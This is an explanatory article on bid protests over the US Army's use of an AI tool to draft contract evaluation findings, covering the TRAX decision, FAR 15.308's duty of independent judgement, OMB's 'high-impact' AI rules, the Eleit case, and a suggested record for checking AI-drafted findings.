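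TRAX still lost. The evaluations that decided the award, those of TRAX and Southwest Range, had little in common with the AI reports on the two companies. TRAX could not trace to AI any error in the findings it challenged, and the near-identical passages concerned a company that was not part of the dispute. According to a second article in the National Law Review, the court held that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance. It also held that AI's possible contribution to the Army's findings was no reason to give them less deference.

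There is a good argument for this result. An accurate finding is accurate whether a person or a machine drafted it, and a bidder who can't identify a mistake that mattered has not shown that it deserved to win. Without this rule, a bidder could overturn a sound award just because an evaluator had opened an AI report.

The opposing argument is that courts defer to evaluators because they are experts who have exercised judgement. If a board copies an AI draft without checking it, there is no judgement to defer to, even if the draft is right. TRAX made this argument in its complaint, writing that the court refers to "agency judgments and discretion, not algorithms". Ira Rushing, a procurement lawyer, had told Federal News Network that agencies would now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed whatever AI produced. The court did not require this, and the burden of proof stayed with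 TRAX.

The outcome might have been different if the third bidder had sued, because it could have shown that the evaluation of its bid closely followed the AI report. It would still have needed to find an error in the copied passages or show that the board had never reviewed them. The decision came from a trial court, so other judges may disagree.

In an earlier protest, Salient CRGT alleged that part of the Defense Department had used AI instead of human evaluators to assess bids. GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned on 5 January 2026. Law firm Burr & Forman's article *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* suggests that the company gave up because it lacked information to support the claim. After the TRAX decision, a company in this position has a stronger basis for asking which officials received an AI report on its bid, and it can start asking at the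 debriefing after an award.

In a separate order on 5 October 2026, the court asked for more information about the Army's declarations. The government's answer does not seem to be public. The order does not change the award, but it suggests that the judge was not satisfied with how the Army had described its use of the tool.

### The duty of independent judgement

The main rule on how officials must make and document these choices is *15.308 Source selection decision* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's rulebook for buying. It requires the source selection authority to compare the proposals against all the criteria in the solicitation. She may use others' reports, but the decision must represent her independent judgement. She must also document her reasons, including what the government gains by paying a higher price, though she doesn't have to quantify that gain.

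The rule does not mention AI, and Federal News Network reports that no other acquisition rule specifically covers AI in bid evaluation. An official can probably treat an AI report like any other analysis, reading and questioning it before making up her own mind. She would break the rule if she simply signed whatever the tool recommended.

At White Sands, however, the more serious questions were about the board. Under the U.S. Army's *Chapter 3 Evaluation and Decision Process*, the board identifies each proposal's strengths, weaknesses and risks but may not compare proposals; the source selection authority makes the comparison. TRAX complained that the authority had simply adopted the board's findings.

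Adopting the board's findings is normal, and FAR 15.308 allows it. But if AI drafted the findings and nobody on the board checked them, the source selection authority could weigh a weakness that doesn't exist. He would have used independent judgement to compare the proposals, but without any independent check of the facts. The rule places its duty on him, so officials who want the facts checked need to instruct the board separately.

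The government is also rewriting the FAR, although 15.308 was still in the published regulation in August 2026. *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, a law firm's guide, explains that agencies are adopting the new text through class deviations, which allow a whole agency to depart from the published rules before they formally change. The Nash & Cibinic Report's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul of Part 15* (2025) prints the new outline, in which source selection moves to a different subpart and the number 15.308 disappears. An official running a new competition should therefore check her agency's current text, because the duty may appear elsewhere and in different words.

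### Was FAST TRACK "high-impact" AI?

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has stricter rules for AI that it calls "high-impact". Its April 2025 memorandum applies the term to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies using such AI must follow minimum risk practices, such as testing it before use and having people oversee it.

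It isn't clear that these rules applied at White Sands. If the board rejected the AI reports, as the Army maintained, they were not a principal basis for any decision. The rules are more likely to have covered the evaluation of the third bidder, because a rating that follows an AI draft sentence for sentence could well have the draft as its principal basis. Even so, applying them would require arguing that losing a contract affects a company's rights in the sense OMB intended. TRAX's case seems to have depended on ordinary procurement law instead.

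Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) uses "high-impact" for the Defense Department's bid evaluations generally, but a journalist's description does not determine whether the rules apply. David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, complains that few civilian agencies report their use of AI in bid evaluation as high-impact. According to Washington Technology, he said these agencies have either not adopted the minimum practices or not disclosed them. The agencies may instead have decided that their tools only assist the evaluators and so fall outside the definition. An agency that takes this view should be able to show what its evaluators did themselves, which requires much the same records as the stricter rules.

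### An evaluation blocked for lack of reasons

The Army lost a different case, *Eleit Technology v. United States*, in January 2026 because it failed to explain its ratings. The case concerned an order from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. Perry (2026) describes it in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*. He does not mention AI.

Eleit and its rival LogiCore both received the rating "Acceptable". In five worksheets, the evaluators largely repeated the solicitation's definition of that rating. They wrote that the proposals "meet requirements", listed no strengths or weaknesses, and cited nothing in either proposal to justify the rating. The solicitation had asked for the greatest overall benefit, with technical features counting for more than price, so the official making the choice needed to know how the two proposals differed. The solicitation also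 required any cited experience to be less than five years old. LogiCore cited much older work, and the evaluators left no record of whether they had noticed.

The Court of Federal Claims blocked the order. It did not need to decide whether the ratings were wrong, because it could not review ratings given without reasons. The Army had used a simplified buying procedure, but the court held that the Army still had to connect its ratings to the contents of the proposal.

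TRAX lost even though AI had been involved, because the Army's file contained specific reasons that GAO and the court could compare with the bids. Eleit, whose case involved no suggestion of AI, won because the file contained hardly any reasons. A company that suspects AI use but can't prove it may therefore have a better chance if it challenges missing reasons rather than the tool. The second National Law Review article similarly suggests that an unexplained rating could support a challenge even without proof that AI caused a particular error.

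AI could make this kind of failure rarer but harder to detect. A tool like FAST TRACK can write a paragraph of specific reasons for every rating, so it would never leave a worksheet with only "meet requirements" on it. Such a paragraph would probably have helped the Army against Eleit. But a court reading it could not tell whether any evaluator had held those reasons or compared them with the proposal.

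### The minimum record

The two sides at White Sands argued mostly about questions of fact that a short record made at the time could have answered. The last column of the table is invented. It shows what the entries for the "mirroring" weakness might have looked like if AI had drafted it and an evaluator had then checked it.

| Question in the dispute | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
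| Which findings did AI draft? | The unedited AI report, and the origin of each finding | FAST TRACK drafted this weakness. The file holds its full report on TRAX. |
| Who saw them, and when? | Every recipient, with times, and the time the board finished its evaluation | Two evaluators received the report on 3 September. The board finished on 20 September. |
| What did someone check against the bid? | The page, the passage, the checker's name and the result | Evaluator A read page 31. It mentions mirroring, but in a different section. She deleted the weakness. |
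| Why did the official agree with the evaluation? | The reasons for the choice, and the findings that it depends on | Southwest Range's staffing and handover plans justify the extra $29.4 million. The deleted weakness played no part. |

The first entry would have shown whether AI invented the weakness, but some tools make it difficult to keep the unedited report. Burr & Forman quote a US Special Operations Command solicitation that allows officials to use AI to summarise bids and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. According to the solicitation, the system does not save the reports it generates. The TRAX decision is of little use to a bidder if the report that officials considered no longer exists. The court did not require agencies to preserve every AI analysis, so the evaluators would have to save a copy themselves.

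With the second entry, an official could have attached a log of the recipients to the first declaration, and the Army would not have needed to rely on people's memories. The time the board finished matters as much as the time of the AI report, because the court had to infer which came first from the similarity of the two texts.

The third entry would have helped most, because it could have prevented the error instead of only explaining it. The board recorded 15 findings on the mission capability of TRAX and Southwest Range. If each takes 20 minutes to check, the whole check takes five hours, which is very little for a contract worth about $450 million. Each entry should quote the passage, because an evaluator in a hurry can tick a box without opening the proposal but can't easily quote a passage that isn't there.

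The fourth entry is close to what 15.308 already requires. At White Sands, the source selection authority's written reasons were enough for GAO to conclude that the weakness hadn't influenced him. But GAO had to infer this partly from his silence about it, so the conclusion would have been safer if he had stated directly which findings his choice depended on.

A record like this covers only written findings. If FAST TRACK had left out a real strength in TRAX's bid and the evaluators had started from its list, there would have been no finding to label or check, and TRAX could not have traced the omission to AI. To catch such omissions, one evaluator could list each bid's strengths before opening the AI report, and a later reviewer could compare that list with the AI's.
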